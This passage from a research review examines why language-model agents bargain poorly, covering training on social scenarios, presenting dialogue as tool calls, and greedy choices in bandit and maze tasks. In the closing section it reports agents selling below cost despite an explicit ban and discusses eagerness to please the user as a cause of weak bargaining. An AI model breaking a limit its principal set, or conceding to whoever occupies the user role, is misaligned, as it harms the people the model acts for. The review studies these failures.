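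The training changed who took the initiative. In the board-game episode, the untrained Ethan went along with whatever Benjamin said, while the trained Ethan proposed a timer and agreed with Benjamin on ninety seconds per turn.

The main results don't separate partners used in training from new ones, so the best evidence of transfer comes from new scenarios. On AgentSense, a set of scenes drawn from film and television scripts, the share of goals achieved rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points across four trained models. The weakest model, Gemma-3-4B, gained 21.8 points, but Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 86%, gained only 1.2.

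All these scores again come from a model judge. Its scores agreed closely with people's on 100 conversations, but it might still overrate the trained models in particular, as GPT-4 did in the earlier study. To check, the researchers would need to compare human and automatic scores separately for trained and untrained agents.

### Conversations as tool calls

Chen and colleagues improved bargaining by presenting dialogue as tool use, without changing the models. When a model uses a tool such as web search, it writes a structured command, receives the result and continues with its task. In their setup, the buyer put its message in a command, and the seller's answer came back as the result. The goals, partners and permitted actions stayed the same.

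They tested two models on the Craigslist negotiations, with 200 tasks repeated three times each and GPT-6-Luna as the seller. A margin of 1 again means that the buyer got its target price:

| Format | Qwen3.8-Flash, margin | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, margin | Qwen, target met | DeepSeek, target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without reasoning | 0.40 | 0.16 | 12% | 2% |
| Chat with reasoning | 0.51 | 0.38 | 13% | 7% |
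| Tool calls with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.51 | 29% | 16% |

For the antique chair in Sotopia, Qwen's improvement from 0.51 to 0.73 would lower the price from about $82.45 to $81.35. The margins varied by no more than 0.02 between repeats, so the differences are not noise. The buyers still reached a deal in more than 90% of negotiations, so they did not get better prices by giving up on difficult sellers.

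#### What the format alone explains

The tool format also changed what the model could remember. In ordinary chat, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after each reply, so on the next turn it saw only what the two sides had said. With tool calls, it kept its earlier reasoning. Chen and colleagues therefore added a version of ordinary chat in which Qwen also kept its reasoning:

| Task and measure | Chat | Chat, reasoning kept | Tool calls |
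|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling, buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Hard Sotopia tasks, goal score out of 10 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support, overall score out of 4 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Persuasion, average donation out of $2 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |

Keeping the reasoning accounts for 0.06 of the 0.22 gain in the buyer's margin, or about a quarter, and the tool format accounts for the other 0.16. Keeping the reasoning explains none of the gain on the other tasks. This breakdown is available for only one model because DeepSeek couldn't keep its reasoning in ordinary chat.

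Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain either. In every task, both models used at least 42% fewer words and symbols to reason about each decision in the tool format than in ordinary chat.

#### Why a format might matter

The buyers gained mainly by opening lower. For an item listed at $1,000, they opened about $37 lower with tool calls than in chat with reasoning. They then raised their offers by about $18 more during the talks and paid about $20 less. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the models considered leaving room to bargain in both formats but chose different opening prices.

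In ordinary chat, the seller's messages appear in the place of the user's, and assistant training taught the model to help the user. With tool calls, the seller becomes a source of information, so the habit of pleasing the user may no longer apply. In Sotopia, agents using tool calls were also much more likely to end a conversation themselves. Qwen did so in 78% of episodes with tool calls, compared with 52% in chat with reasoning.

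But the tool format also improved emotional support, where the goal is to accommodate the other person. In 13 of 18 selected conversations, the model asked a question that drew out new information, compared with 2 of 18 in ordinary chat. The researchers picked these scenarios because scores had risen, so the difference is probably smaller elsewhere. The improvement suggests that the format does more than make models less accommodating.

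A broader explanation fits both results. Developers train current models to complete long tasks with tools, and the tool format may bring out the persistence and planning that the models learned from that training. Testing a model without such training could help to decide between the explanations. The tool format should improve that model's performance too if the seller's place in the chat is what matters, but not if the format draws on training with tools.

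### Failing to act with nobody to please

In a bandit problem, a player tries several buttons with different average payouts to find the best one, with no one else to please or offend. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, April 2025) used such problems to measure the knowing-doing gap.

Researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to write out a standard algorithm, use it to score every button and then press one. The algorithm adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons the player has rarely tried. If one button has paid an average of 0.5 over ten tries and another paid 0.4 on its only try, bonuses of 0.7 and 2.2 bring their scores to 1.2 and 2.6. The player should then press the second button again to learn more about it.

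The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time. Even then, it usually pressed the best button it had already tried (58%) rather than the one it had identified (21%). The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all decisions or only of those with correct reasoning. Either way, when the model's reasoning was correct, it acted on it less than a quarter of the time.

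The researchers then trained the two smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning. Afterward, both models lost less reward through bad choices. The share of available buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. With short histories, it repeated the most frequent earlier action 35% of the time, down from 70%. But the researchers had measured the gap between reasoning and action in the 27B model, which they didn't train, so the results show better decisions but don't directly show a smaller gap.

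Some simple changes helped even more. When the researchers made the 27B model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the algorithm. The model could choose well once it had the information, but it didn't gather that information on its own. The required price checks in Project Vend helped for a similar reason. The sellers in the July study resembled the greedy bandit player when they settled for a good early bid without finding out what other buyers could pay.

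In October 2026, Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap when gpt-oss-20b moved through a maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. They compared the model's moves before and after it had reasoned. Reasoning reduced its belief-action gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the researchers could then read its position in the maze less precisely from its internal activity. So reasoning seems to have helped the model act on its beliefs without making them more exact. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

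The researchers also tried to control the model's moves. When they inserted part of the model's reasoning from a different decision, the model tended to follow it. Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect, even where that activity clearly contained the relevant information.

### Which explanations hold up

Unclear goals are the weakest of the four explanations. Models sold below cost despite an explicit ban, and the tool format improved prices while the goal stayed the same. Vague instructions can't explain why a model breaks an explicit limit, though they can still make an agent concede more than its user would like, especially when they don't say how hard to bargain.

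The chat format matters, at least for the two models that Chen and colleagues tested. The same parameters produced margins of 0.51 and 0.73, so a model has no single level of bargaining skill. It is still unclear whether chat makes models accommodating or just worse at pursuing goals, though the results for emotional support favour the second explanation.

The evidence on training with single replies is mixed. The April buyer improved greatly by practising whole negotiations, which fits this explanation. However, Sotopia-RL also improved its agent by training on separate replies, and the imitation stage in the study by Bergemann and colleagues taught one turn at a time. Training on whole conversations with ArCHer produced no improvement. What the reward measures and how often the agent receives it seem to matter at least as much as how far ahead the agent plans.

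Eagerness to please is still a plausible explanation for a buyer that opens near its maximum price and gives in at the first refusal. It can't be the only reason models fail to act on what they know, because they also fail to do so in bandit problems and mazes, where there is no counterpart to please. None of these experiments tests it directly, since they all add something to a finished model. A direct test would give copies of one pre-trained model different amounts of assistant training, then have them all bargain over the same products with the same instructions.
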